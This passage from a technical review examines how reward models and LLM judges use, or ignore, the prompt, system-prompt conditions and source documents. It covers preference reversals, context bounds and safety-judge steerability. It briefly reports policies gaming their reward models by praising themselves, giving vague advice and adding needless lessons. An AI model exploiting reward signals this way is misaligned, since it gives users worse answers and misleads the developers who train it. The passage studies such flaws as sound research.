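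The effect on a policy was larger. When the reward model picked the best of 64 responses, the average length of its picks fell from 2,992 characters to 1,770, and their length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 41% to 63%. Liu and colleagues also planted an artifact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses in the training data. The ordinary reward model then tended to pick responses with that opening, and the one trained on borrowed responses did so less.

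Still, a model can solve most of the new pairs by checking the topic. It can reject an answer about sourdough to a question about ibuprofen without reading any word limit in the prompt. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) similarly argues that such augmentation can be coarse, and proposes rewriting responses to change specific attributes.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, measure directly how much of the prompt a response reflects. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from a representation of the response. A small reconstruction error, s, means that the response reveals a lot about what the user asked. The error then enters the pairwise loss, with a strength k:

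−log σ((r_c − r_r) + k·(s_c − s_r))

The subscripts c and r stand for the chosen and rejected responses. When the chosen response reveals more about the prompt, s_c − s_r is negative, so the loss is higher and the model has to widen the gap between its scores to compensate. This raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%.

The decoder preferred a good response to a rewrite with a different style in 87.7% of cases, but it was no better than chance at telling chosen responses from rejected ones. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the decoder adds something human labels don't contain. It also suggests that the decoder mainly detects the subject of the prompt. Lu and colleagues had to switch the term off for some pairs because a refusal of a harmful request can look off-topic. An instruction to leave something out might cause the same problem, since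 a response can follow it perfectly without showing any trace of it.

Treating a feature such as length as an artifact can be a mistake when the prompt gives instructions about it. If the system prompt sets a limit of 60 words, for example, the score should depend partly on length. Methods in two 2026 papers carry this risk. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* splits the network's internal representation in two and keeps attributes such as length out of the part that determines the score. *DynaCF* leaves the prompt unchanged, rewrites the chosen response to neutralise features such as formatting, verbosity and tone, and treats a large change in the reward gap as a fault.

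### Changing the prompt and keeping the response

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the response the same and rescored it under different prompts. They used a fixed instruction such as "Please respond.", four unrelated prompts drawn at random, three related tasks, and three paraphrases of the original prompt.

When a fixed instruction replaces the original prompt, the reward model can't see the request. On HelpSteer, the reward models' average scores for each prompt had correlations of 0.40 or more with the average human ratings (the highest was 0.58) when the models saw the original prompts. With the fixed instruction, no model's correlation was above 0.15, and the lowest was −0.03. Some of that drop may be due to the unusual input, since few real conversations begin with "Please respond." On HelpSteer2, scores still varied between prompts about as much as they did with the original prompts,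 because responses to the same prompt resemble one another. A developer who looked only at that variation could wrongly conclude that the prompt made no difference.

The table shows the results of other substitutions on HelpSteer2, in standard deviations of the original scores. The first three numeric columns show how far the average score fell. The partial-question column covers fewer than 200 prompts. The last column shows how far scores moved on average, up or down, when only the wording changed.

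| Reward model | Unrelated prompt | Related task | Part of the question | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 3.16 | 2.16 | 1.15 | 0.18 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 3.60 | 2.55 | 1.26 | 0.23 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 1.09 | 1.08 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 3.65 | 1.90 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| URM 8B | 3.25 | 2.16 | 1.29 | 0.20 |
| DPA 7B | 3.37 | 1.77 | 0.96 | 0.12 |

These models react to the prompt. In 88% to 99% of cases, a response scored higher under its own prompt than under any of the four unrelated ones. Offsets can't explain the average drop in score under unrelated prompts, because the prompts were swapped at random, so the wrong ones have the same average offset as the right ones.

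This result and Mao and colleagues' finding that swapping prompts hardly changed the gaps between scores could both be true of the same reward model, because the two tests measure different things, although the two teams tested different models. Suppose two responses score 5 and 3 under their own prompt and 1 and −1 under an unrelated one. Both scores drop by 4 points, so the model's scores reflect the mismatch, but the gap is still 2.

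Formatting also affects how much the prompt changes the score. The input format for most of these models includes a marker at the end of the conversation, and removing it cut the penalty for an unrelated prompt from 3.16 to 0.51 for the first model in the table. A developer who forgets the marker could wrongly conclude that the model ignores prompts.

### The wrong topic and the wrong word limit

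The penalties shrink as the substituted prompt gets closer to the original. Some of this shrinkage is correct, because a full answer to a question also answers part of it. But changing a single constraint is an even smaller edit. "Explain what ibuprofen is for in under 60 words" and the same request with a limit of 200 words share a topic, a task and nearly all their wording. A reward model could heavily penalize an answer about sourdough yet give a 140-word answer about ibuprofen the same score under both limits. A checker that tests only the constraint would detect that the 140-word answer breaks the 60-word limit, but it would accept an answer about sourdough that was short enough.

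Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did not test the effect of changing a single constraint, but they ran the six models on RewardBench 2. Its Focus section tests whether a model prefers answers that stay on topic, and its Precise IF section tests exact instructions. URM scored 97% on Focus but 46% on Precise IF, where the highest score among the six was 49%. DPA had the lowest Precise IF score, 30%, despite a large penalty for unrelated prompts. Tulu 3 had by far the smallest such penalty and scored 36%. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, and the two sections may differ in difficulty, but a model can evidently penalize unrelated prompts heavily and still do poorly on exact instructions.

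A test for one constraint needs two responses as well as two versions of the prompt. Suppose a reward model gives a 140-word answer 3 points and a 50-word answer 2 points when there is no limit. With a limit of 60 words in the prompt, it gives them 1 and 0. The long answer has lost 2 points, which looks like a penalty for breaking the limit, but the short answer has lost just as much. The model has only changed its offset, and a policy trained on these scores would still learn to write the long answer. The quantity to check is the change in the gap:

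D = [r(x, c, short) − r(x, c, long)] − [r(x, c′, short) − r(x, c′, long)]

Here c is the prompt's conditions with the limit, and c′ is the same conditions without it. Any offset cancels, and in this example D is (0 − 1) − (2 − 3) = 0. A positive D would show that the limit moved the preference in the right direction, but unless the first bracket is also positive, the model still ranks the long answer first. Sets of two responses and two prompts like this one can also be used to train reward models that are meant to follow changed criteria.

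## Training reward models to score against stated conditions

A conditional reward model is meant to change its scores when the stated conditions change. It takes the request x, the conditions c and a response y, and it outputs one number, r(x, c, y). Developers usually put c in the prompt as ordinary text. The loss can be the Bradley-Terry loss with c added:

−log σ(r(x, c, y₊) − r(x, c, y₋))

Here y₊ is the response that should win under c, and y₋ is the other one. Adding c to the formula doesn't guarantee that the network will use it, just as including the request didn't, so the training pairs have to be ones the network can't rank correctly without using c.

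### The same pair with opposite labels

A preference reversal does this by ranking the same two responses in opposite orders under two criteria. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of reversals in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. In one of them, the user asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Response A covers vitamin C and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada in the 1960s, while Response B is about sales and supply chains. A should win if the criterion is nutritional facts and history, and B should win if it is the economic impact on the food industry.

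Suppose a reward model scores A 2 points above B whatever the criterion. Its loss is 0.13 under the first criterion and 2.13 under the second, or 2.25 in total. More generally, a model that ignores the criterion has the same gap g between A and B both times, and its total loss is

−log σ(g) − log σ(−g)

The derivative is 2σ(g) − 1, which is zero only when g is 0. A model that doesn't use the criterion therefore minimizes its loss by scoring A and B equally, for a total of 2·ln 2, or about 1.39. A model that uses the criterion can score A higher by 2 under the first criterion and B higher by 2 under the second, which reduces the total to about 0.25. Wider gaps bring it closer to zero.

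A reversal therefore penalizes any preference for A that doesn't depend on the criterion, whether that preference comes from length, bullet points or confident prose. If A is longer, the longer response wins once and loses once, so length predicts the label exactly half the time. Liu and colleagues' borrowed responses only reduced that figure to 53%.

The loss still doesn't determine the offset between scores for different requests, and now it doesn't determine the offset between scores under different criteria either. Developers therefore can't assume that a 7 under one criterion is better than a 4 under another.

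### Choosing a context, then judging within it

People comparing two responses agree with each other only about 65% of the time. Pitis and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to missing context. They borrow economist Amartya Sen's term "basic" for a value judgment that is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances. Most judgments about responses are not basic. For instance, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor.

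They propose to split each preference into two steps: choose a context, then judge the responses within it. A person can supply the context, or a model can infer it. To see where errors come from, write Δ_c for the true gap between two responses in context c, and P(c | x) for the probability of that context given the request. A hat marks the model's estimate. The true overall gap is the average Δ = Σ_c P(c | x)·Δ_c, which is the same kind of average that a request-only judge should learn from ratings. The error is then

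Δ − Δ̂ = Σ_c P(c | x)·Δ_c − Σ_c P̂(c | x)·Δ̂_c

Adding and subtracting Σ_c P(c | x)·Δ̂_c and regrouping gives a bound:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ_c P(c | x)·|Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + Σ_c |Δ̂_c|·|P(c | x) − P̂(c | x)|

The first sum is the error in judging within each context, and the second comes from misjudging how likely each context is. If there is one true context c and the model guesses ĉ, the bound becomes

|Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

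Suppose a user needs text about ibuprofen for a label, and a short answer should score 2 points higher than a long one. A judge that is told about the label scores the short answer 1.5 points higher. Without that information, the same judge wrongly assumes the user wants a full explanation and scores the short answer 1 point lower. Its error is then 3 points, of which 2.5 come from assuming the wrong context and 0.5 would remain even with the right one. Giving the judge the real instruction removes the 2.5 points.

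Making the context more specific shifts error from judging the responses to inferring the context. With no context, there is nothing to infer, so all the error lies in the judging. If the context simply named the preferred response, judging would be trivial, but inferring the context would be as hard as writing the answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that the trade-off between these extremes is smooth.

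### Building and testing the reversals

The researchers built the dataset from 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo picked two criteria and wrote one response to suit each. The researchers told it to avoid direct opposites, such as conciseness and detail, and to make both responses good. It then criticised its own samples and rejected the doubtful ones, which left about 32,000.

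Next, it wrote a scenario for each criterion, which describes a user who would care about that criterion but doesn't state it. For the pizza essay, one scenario describes a student finishing a nutrition project, and the other describes a student preparing for a business competition. More filtering left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. When the researchers labelled 100 samples of each kind blind, they agreed with 97% of the criteria labels and 95% of the scenario labels.

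The data is deliberately easy, to keep the labels reliable. In the pizza example, a network could succeed by matching the word "economic" in the criterion to the same word in the response. The instructions to GPT-4 Turbo also ruled out criteria about the level of detail, so the dataset is a poor test of word limits.

Pitis and colleagues then trained Mistral RM, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, on about 34,000 samples, which took eight hours on one GPU. About 60% of the samples came from the reversals, and the rest were ordinary comparisons with a generic context such as "Overall quality" or "N/A". Each reversal supplied one criterion and one scenario, drawn at random, so the model didn't necessarily see both labels for a pair. The random draw serves the same purpose as showing both labels, because it makes either response equally likely to win.

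Without context, every judge tested scored close to 50% on the reversals, as it should. The table shows the results with context. The third column uses system prompts from another team's dataset, Multifaceted Bench. The last two columns use 1,000 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The nonsense criterion asks for senseless responses and random ratings, so agreement with the human preferences should fall to 50%. The inverted criterion asks the judge to rate bad responses higher, so agreement should fall well below 50%.

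| Judge | Criteria | Scenarios | System prompts | Nonsense criterion | Inverted criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral RM, before training | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| Mistral RM, after training | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% | 53.5% | 51.8% |
| Prometheus-2 7B | 79.9% | 67.5% | 64.4% | 68.5% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% | 45.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% |

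The 98.5% and 96.2% scores are on test data made in the same way as the training data. The rise from 67.9% to 78.7% on system prompts is better evidence, because a different team wrote those prompts. GPT-4 Turbo's scores are probably a little low, because it gave whole-number ratings and the researchers broke ties at random.

Even after training, the model did not fully follow instructions. With no context, it agreed with the Chatbot Arena preferences 77% of the time, so fully reversing its judgments would lower agreement to about 23%. When the model was instructed to reverse them, agreement fell only to 52%, so the instruction cancelled its usual preference but did not reverse it. On another dataset, Preference Bench, agreement fell to 29%.

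Training a reward model on data that includes criteria is not enough to make it use them. Prometheus-2 was trained on 300,000 samples that each came with a criterion, yet its judgments still matched 88% of the Preference Bench labels when it was given the nonsense criterion. The criteria in this kind of data rarely change the answer. Mistral RM predicted 89% of the Preference Bench labels without seeing the criteria.

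Pitis and colleagues tested this more directly by training Mistral RM on 40,000 samples from the training set that accompanies Preference Bench. Its accuracy on system prompts fell from 67.9% to 64.1%, whereas the mixture with reversals had raised it to 78.7%. The two mixtures differed in other ways, but the result suggests that the reversals matter more than simply including a criterion. The mixture with reversals also improved the accuracy of a smaller, 2-billion-parameter reward model based on Gemma, from 76% to 97% on criteria and from 60% to 68% on system prompts.

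### Where opposite labels can come from

Negating principles is an easy way to create training examples whose labels depend on the stated conditions. In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) wrote a list of principles and an opposite for each. A language model compared two responses under every principle, and the difference between its log-probabilities for choosing A and B measured how strongly the principle favoured either one. Each training example contained a random selection of principles, some of them negated, and the principle that most strongly favoured one response decided the label. For example, if conciseness favours response A most strongly, A wins, but B should win if the example instead contains the negated principle, which tells the response to avoid answering directly. The researchers found that negated principles also helped the reward model to understand prohibitions.

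*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) started from existing comparisons and had GPT-4o write a criterion that favoured one response or the other. Three other models checked that the label followed from the criterion. The resulting 69,000 pairs, covering text and images, were combined with 248,000 ordinary pairs to train reward models with a Bradley-Terry loss. The criterion went in the system message. On a benchmark with criteria written by people, the trained models reached 73.7% without ties. The tasks differ, but this is far below Pitis and colleagues' 98.5%, which is a reason not to read too much into synthetic criteria.

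Changing the retrieved documents can also reverse a preference. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes pairs in which an attempted answer beats an abstention if the documents contain enough to answer the question, and loses otherwise. From 100 questions with six sets of documents each, the researchers made 3,600 comparisons and kept the 1,220 that were not ties. A fixed order of rules determines each label, so nobody has to invent a criterion.

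Conditions can also be much broader. The reward model in the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) received a different system prompt for each kind of data, such as dialogue, poetry or mathematics. This let one network learn from 2.4 million comparisons whose standards conflicted, whereas Llama 2's developers had used separate reward models. But the network may often be able to infer which standard applies from the question itself, as with the original HH-RLHF data, so broad conditions give it less incentive to use the system prompt than reversals do.

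InternLM2's developers also changed the loss. If P is the probability that the model gives to the correct winner, the loss for a pair is

−(1 − 2·max(0, P − ½))² · log P

At P = 0.88, the factor multiplying the loss is about 0.06, so an easy pair has almost no effect on training. At P = 0.12, the factor is 1 and the full loss applies. A further penalty keeps scores between −5 and 5. This somewhat limits offsets, but it pulls scores toward zero rather than toward what the responses deserve.

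For length instructions, developers can keep the response and vary the instruction, which is the idea behind response-conditioned Bradley-Terry training. Let c be a limit of 60 words and c′ a demand for at least 200. A 50-word answer should score higher under c, and a 300-word answer should score higher under c′. If the model gets both comparisons right, then

[r(x, c, short) − r(x, c′, short)] + [r(x, c′, long) − r(x, c, long)] > 0

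These are the four terms of the earlier quantity D, so D must be positive. A positive D doesn't guarantee that the short answer scores higher under the 60-word limit, so developers also need comparisons between two responses under the same instruction.

### Ranking a list or answering yes or no

A conditional reward model can learn from ranked lists of responses instead of pairs. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to read a principle, a request and a list of responses, reason in writing, and then score and rank every response. The team wrote 200 principles, using 150 for training and keeping 50 for a benchmark, RABench. Four large language models supplied the scores and rankings, and an algorithm looked for an order that most of them supported.

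The reward model was trained with reinforcement learning. Agreement with the consensus made up 85% of its reward, and the format of its output made up the rest. Confusing a response worth 5 with one worth 2 was penalized more than confusing a 2 with a 1. This training raised accuracy on RABench from the base model's 71.3% to 81.9%, while training the base model to imitate the same data lowered it to 62.3%. GPT-4.1, one of the four models that had supplied the labels, scored 82.5%.

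Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, asked a simpler question about one response at a time: does it satisfy this principle, yes or no? The reward is the difference between two log-probabilities:

r(x, c, y) = log P(yes | x, c, y) − log P(no | x, c, y)

If the model assigns a probability of 90% to "yes" and 10% to "no", the reward is ln 9, or about 2.2. Unlike a pairwise score, this number is meaningful on its own, because adding a constant to it would change the probability and therefore the loss. The score takes only one token to compute, whereas judges that write out their reasoning can take over 100 times as long. Wang and colleagues call theirs the first reward model of this fast kind to accept user-specified principles, but the models of Sun and colleagues and Pitis and colleagues came earlier.

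The principles came from people's written comments on responses. A language model turned each comment into statements such as "code readability: no" and had to cite the words that supported them. The researchers dropped statements whose principle was only partly satisfied and kept a principle only if the other annotators had mentioned something similar. This cut 1.2 million statements to about 33,000 distinct ones, covering 1,414 principles. More than half the principles were single words, such as "clarity". Volunteers who checked a sample agreed with 88.9% of the extracted statements.

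### How much of the gain comes from the criterion

Wang and colleagues compared their principle-following model with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models score correct answers above stylish ones, the principle-following model scored 83.6% and the Bradley-Terry model 78.5%. The gap was widest on the hard part of the benchmark, where the wrong answer is more detailed or better formatted. There the scores were 80.5% and 64.2%. On JudgeBench, another test of correctness, they were 76.3% and 68.9%.

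For these tests, the researchers gave the model whichever principle best described each part of the benchmark. When they used "accuracy of information" throughout, its score fell to 81.9% on RM-Bench and 70.9% on JudgeBench. With this single principle, the model kept about two thirds of its advantage on RM-Bench but only about a quarter on JudgeBench. Training on many principles seems to improve a judge even when it applies just one. Pitis and colleagues also wrote contexts to suit the parts of RewardBench, and accuracy with these contexts rose from 83.3% before training on reversals to 87.1% after.

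Reward models can do well on principle-following benchmarks without being given a principle. PrincipleBench, which Wang and colleagues made from human annotations, covers qualities such as clarity and relevance. The principle-following model scored 91.6% on it, but the Bradley-Terry model scored 89.5%. On RABench, a version of Yu and colleagues' model trained and run without principles scored 67.4%. All the responses on RABench came from models told to follow the principle, so a judge can do fairly well by recognising the more capable writer. A set of reversals removes this shortcut, so it better tests whether a reward model uses its conditions.

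Comparisons between published scores need care too. Yu and colleagues reported 86.4% on RM-Bench, but Wang and colleagues found that this figure used the wrong kind of average and corrected it to 83.1%. They also found that the same model scored 77.1% on JudgeBench when the better response came first and 65.1% when it came second. Scoring each response separately avoids this order effect. Wang and colleagues' own reasoning model, which scores responses this way, reached 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, but only 83.8% on PrincipleBench. They suspect its base model had learned to reason mainly about correctness.

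### Who writes the conditions and who sees them

| Reward model | Conditions | Who writes them for training |
|---|---|---|
| *InternLM2 Technical Report* | A system prompt for each domain | Developers |
| Sun and colleagues | Principles and their negations | Researchers |
| Pitis and colleagues | Criteria and scenarios | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Yu and colleagues | Principles, which can set priorities | Researchers |
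| Wang and colleagues | Short yes-or-no principles | A language model, from annotators' comments |
| Jin and colleagues | Free-form criteria | GPT-4o |

Users or developers can write new conditions for most of these models after training. InternLM2's developers instead chose a prompt for each domain themselves. None of these models was trained on conditions from the system prompts of real applications, which tend to be longer and to mix many kinds of instruction.

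The policy often doesn't see the conditions the reward model scores against. In InternLM2's reinforcement learning, only the reward model received the domain prompt. Sun and colleagues gave their reward model three randomly chosen principles for each request, and Wang and colleagues gave theirs one. In both cases, the policy saw only the conversation. In the terms used earlier, these are hidden specifications. If the principles vary at random, the policy can't tell which apply and learns to do well on average across them.

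That can still be useful if the principles describe what the developer generally wants. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B in this way and raised its score on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 when they used the Bradley-Terry model. Sun and colleagues' policy improved from 6.91 to 7.37 on MT-Bench, although their training also included bonuses for length and multilingual answers.

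Yu and colleagues trained for a whole run on the single principle that the policy should refuse harmful requests gently, offer alternatives and avoid refusing safe requests. After training on 2,000 prompts, Qwen3-8B refused slightly fewer safe requests and gave more constructive refusals to unsafe ones. Like the other runs, this one improved a policy's general behaviour. By contrast, a policy has to see the length instruction to learn to write 50 words for one user and 300 for another.

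### When the criterion is wrong

An explicit criterion can move the error from the judging to the choice of criterion. If a model infers the context wrongly or a developer chooses it badly, the judge will apply the wrong standard. The second term of the bound is zero for a judge that ignores criteria, because that judge gives the same gap under c and ĉ. A judge that responds more strongly to its criterion can make larger errors when the criterion is wrong.

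Pitis and colleagues tested their trained model on Chatbot Arena, where nobody had recorded why people preferred one response. Without any context, the model agreed with 77.2% of the preferences. Giving it a criterion that GPT-4 had guessed from the request and both responses raised agreement to 78.1%. When GPT-4 could also see which response the person had chosen, its criterion raised agreement to 90.9%.

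The 90.9% is unrealistic because a criterion written with knowledge of the answer can give the answer away. Pitis and colleagues argue that if a judge can use the right context, much of the problem becomes finding that context. They suggest that annotators might spend their time better describing the context than ranking responses to ambiguous prompts. People can also read and correct a written context.

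They had more success with a context that stays the same across many requests. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the test set according to five invented user profiles. The researchers then inferred each profile from a small number of the choices made under it and gave the inferred profile to their reward model. Average agreement with the labels was 53% without a profile, 64% with one inferred from two choices, 76% with 32 choices, and 80% with the true profile. Inferring a profile this way helps with lasting tastes, but it can't identify a requirement specific to one request, such as an answer having to fit on a label.

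More recent work also finds that inferred criteria are weak guides. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes judges that apply strict rules first and then use softer principles to break ties. About 41% of pairs tied on the rules, and for those pairs the average score on the principles favoured the better response only 58% to 59% of the time. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) covers two 8-billion-parameter models that write their own rubrics and then judge by them. Averaged over five parts of RewardBench 2, Rubric-RM scored 54.4% and Rubric-ARM scored 60.8%.

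This objection applies to standards that somebody has to make up, and is not a reason to hide a condition the developer already has. If the system prompt sets a 60-word limit and the judge receives it, the judge has nothing to infer and the second term of the bound is zero. When standards do have to be made up, their wording matters. Yu and colleagues found that principles worked best when they set clear priorities and had structured rules.

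A bad written principle is at least easy to fix. Sun and colleagues found that their policy learned to praise itself, give general advice instead of solutions, and add needless lessons to its answers. They wrote one new principle against each habit and reused the same reward model. InternLM2's developers, by contrast, collected 20 to 100 new comparisons for each trick their policy had learned and trained their reward model on them.

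Some newer judges can revise the rubric they are given. *AdaPRA* (2026), for example, describes one that evaluates data-science agents. Revision is sensible when the rubric was a model's guess. But if the rubric restates the system prompt, a judge that revises it may penalize the policy for following that prompt.

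## How context changes the verdicts of LLM judges

Like a reward model, an LLM judge may not apply the conditions in its prompt. Researchers can test whether it does by changing only its input.

### The same judge with and without the source

The most direct comparisons come from Kumar and two colleagues at the company Hosho, whose October 2026 paper uses seven public datasets with known errors. A judge assessed every response twice, with prompts that were identical except for one block of text. That block held the source document, retrieved passages or user instruction that the response had to respect, depending on the dataset.

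The comparison described earlier, in which the worst judge with the documents beat the best judge without them, used 1,100 claims from the 11 parts of the LLM-AggreFact dataset. The documents supported half of the claims. The comparison scored judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it doesn't flag, so a judge that flags everything scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the documents and 0.775 to 0.795 with them.

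In another dataset, RAGTruth, people marked the wrong stretches of text in answers that models had written from retrieved passages. The judges had to quote the text they thought was wrong. Their score, F1, combines precision P (how much of the quoted text was wrong) with recall R (how much of the wrong text they quoted):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Judge | F1 without the passages | F1 with the passages |
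|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

Opus gained the most from the passages and Gemini the least. A better judge may therefore be worth paying for when it can see the source, although on LLM-AggreFact the three judges performed about equally well when they had the documents.

Without the source, the judges flagged nearly everything. On FRANK, a set of news summaries, Gemini flagged 93% of the sentences with errors but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the incorrect sentences and 31% of the correct ones. The improvement came entirely from fewer false flags, since Gemini caught slightly fewer errors. Training a policy on the verdicts Gemini gave without the article would penalize correct sentences nearly as often as false ones.

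The source's effect on how many errors a judge finds is harder to measure, because each written complaint has to be matched to an error that a person marked. A small language model did the matching on a larger RAGTruth sample, and by its count the judge found 65% of the errors without the source passages and 91% with them. A second method looks stricter, but it gives credit whenever the judge quotes the right text, whatever the complaint says, so a judge that quotes almost everything scores well. By this method, the judge found 95% of the errors without the passages and 92% with them. Kumar and colleagues sensibly base their conclusions on the results that need no matching.

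The experiment most similar to hiding the system prompt from the judge used IFEval, where programs check whether a response follows its instructions. When the judge received a list of the kinds of constraint that might apply instead of the instruction itself, it caught 37.5% of the violations, compared with 77.9% when it could read the instruction.

The source did not always help. On dialogue it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639, and on long summaries from 0.689 to 0.700. In translation, showing the judge the original text lowered the share of errors it found by 7 points for English to German and 11 for English to Russian. Kumar and colleagues suspect the original drew the judge's attention away from faults in the translation's wording. They also sorted 49 kinds of error by where the evidence lies. The source lowered the share of errors found by 10 points on average when the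 evidence was entirely in the response, as with bad grammar, but raised it by 21 points when the evidence was entirely outside the response.

Before each set of runs, the researchers wrote down numerical predictions. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the bar they had set and 50 went in the predicted direction. The IFEval result, for instance, counts as a failure because they had predicted at most 35% without the instruction and at least 85% with it. They did worst at predicting which individual responses would benefit most from the source. The contrast between blind and informed judges held up much better, so the measurements are a safer guide than the theory. The researchers kept their predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't check when they were written.

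### Context that makes a judge worse

Some kinds of context make a judge's verdicts worse. In the FRANK experiment, the judge's precision was 0.544 with neither the article nor the reference summary, and 0.739 with the article alone. Adding the reference summary to the article lowered precision to 0.579, which removed 82% of the article's benefit. False complaints rose from 31% of the correct sentences to 70%.

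This is probably because two good summaries of one article can mention different facts. If a summary includes a true fact that the reference leaves out, the judge treats it as unsupported, even when it can also see the article. The result changes when there is only one right answer. On HaluEval, a set of factual questions, the judge scored 0.645 with the question and answer, 0.852 when it also had a passage containing the facts, and 0.919 when it had the correct answer instead of the passage. Part of that last score comes from correct responses being easy to recognize, since they simply repeat the reference, but the judge also caught slightly more of the false answers.

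A developer who gives the judge a reference answer should ask how many other answers would be acceptable. For example, a 50-word reference answer describing ibuprofen is a poor standard for judging another 50-word answer that mentions different uses.

An unrelated document also misled the judge. Kumar and colleagues swapped each RAGTruth source for one that belonged to a different item. False complaints rose, as mentioned earlier, but so did the share of real errors that the judge found, from 61% to 76%. The judge found more errors because it flagged more text, some of which happened to be wrong, and not because the wrong document helped. With the right source, it found 92% of the errors and made far fewer false complaints. Adding ten irrelevant documents to the right one reduced performance by only 5 points, so a long prompt that includes the right material is much less of a problem than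 a prompt with the wrong material.

Even adding just the user's question can make a judge's verdicts worse. On the HaluEval questions, the judge scored 0.790 when it saw only the answer and 0.645 when it also saw the question. It flagged 54% of the correct answers with the question and 20% without it. Kumar and colleagues think the question prompted the judge to recall an answer of its own and then use it as a reference. They had predicted the opposite result, and the two prompts differed in wording, so the explanation is uncertain. On RAGTruth, adding the question changed F1 by less than 0.02 for each of the three judges.

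This raises a concern about common judge templates, which give the judge only the request as context. Seeing the request lets a judge catch an answer about the wrong medicine, but it may also encourage the judge to compare the answer with the one it would have given.

Kumar and colleagues tested every combination of the question, the source and a typed list of requirements on 166 answers. They then averaged the effect of adding each input over all the possible orders of adding the three (its Shapley value). The source accounted for the entire 32-point gain in errors found. The list of requirements reduced false complaints the most, by 3.59 per error-free answer. The question improved neither measure. The researchers chose this three-way breakdown after a prediction about four factors had failed, so it needs repeating. Still, it is plausible that telling a judge what counts as a fault makes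 it report fewer false ones.

When the judge saw only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, it found 98% as many errors as with the full source but made slightly more false complaints. Numbering the source's sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint cut false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. A developer could similarly number the rules in a long system prompt and ask the judge to name the rule that a response breaks. Kumar and colleagues did not test this, and rules may be harder to select than facts because the relevant rule might share no words with the response that breaks it.

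### Safety judges and unfamiliar policies

In the experiments so far, the added text mostly supplied facts. A system prompt also contains rules, which can conflict with what the judge learned in training.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested how 13 judges respond to facts and to rules. Ten were general-purpose models and three were built for safety checks. The judges had to decide whether a user's request was safe under a written policy. In some experiments they judged a model's response instead.

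To test the effect of giving judges facts, the researchers collected 194 English requests that contained slang or referred to events after July 2024, about when many of the judges' training data ended. People had written a short explanation of each unfamiliar term. Adding these explanations raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06, or about 10%, while adding explanations of unrelated terms hardly changed it. On a second set of 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the explanations did not consistently help, probably because the judges already knew most of the terms. In both sets, judges were more likely to change their verdicts on requests with rare words.

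To test rules, the researchers kept the requests the same and changed the policy. They measured steerability, the share of verdicts that changed when policy s became policy s′:

Steer = (1/N) · Σ_i 1[f(x_i | s′) ≠ f(x_i | s)]

Here f is the judge's verdict on request x_i, and the bracket equals 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 otherwise.

The original policy was conventional. It covered topics such as misinformation, self-harm and hate, and for most of them it allowed neutral information but not harmful content. Removing this policy from the prompt changed the judges' accuracy by no more than about 0.02. A developer who tested a judge only on this policy would see nearly the same accuracy whether the judge used or ignored the policy.

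Alloula and colleagues then wrote two variants. Under Variant A, every mention of self-harm counted as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. Under Variant B, any mention of a listed topic counted as unsafe, even a request for help. On the multilingual requests, a judge that followed the variants perfectly would have changed more than 15% of its verdicts, but the judges changed about 5% on average.

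The judges could follow an unusual rule when it had nothing to do with harm. When told that any mention of a ball sport was unsafe and everything else was safe, most scored above 95% on texts about sports and other subjects. Under the same rule, every request in the multilingual set should have counted as safe, because none mentioned sport. Most judges applied the rule well here too, but the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, got 15% to 45% of the requests wrong.

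The researchers also removed the word "safety" from the task and asked the judges to sort requests into categories 1 and 2, with the same topics and boundaries as before. With these labels, the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often when the policy changed. This is good evidence that the judges had understood the variants all along, since the neutral labels did not make the rules easier to understand.

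The measure also counts changes in the wrong direction, so a changed verdict is not necessarily correct. The table shows balanced accuracy, in percent, on the multilingual set, with each verdict scored against the policy in its prompt.

| Policy | What the judge assessed | "Safe" or "unsafe" | "1" or "2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Request | 67.2 | 68.1 |
| Variant A | Request | 57.5 | 68.1 |
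| Variant B | Request | 54.1 | 55.9 |
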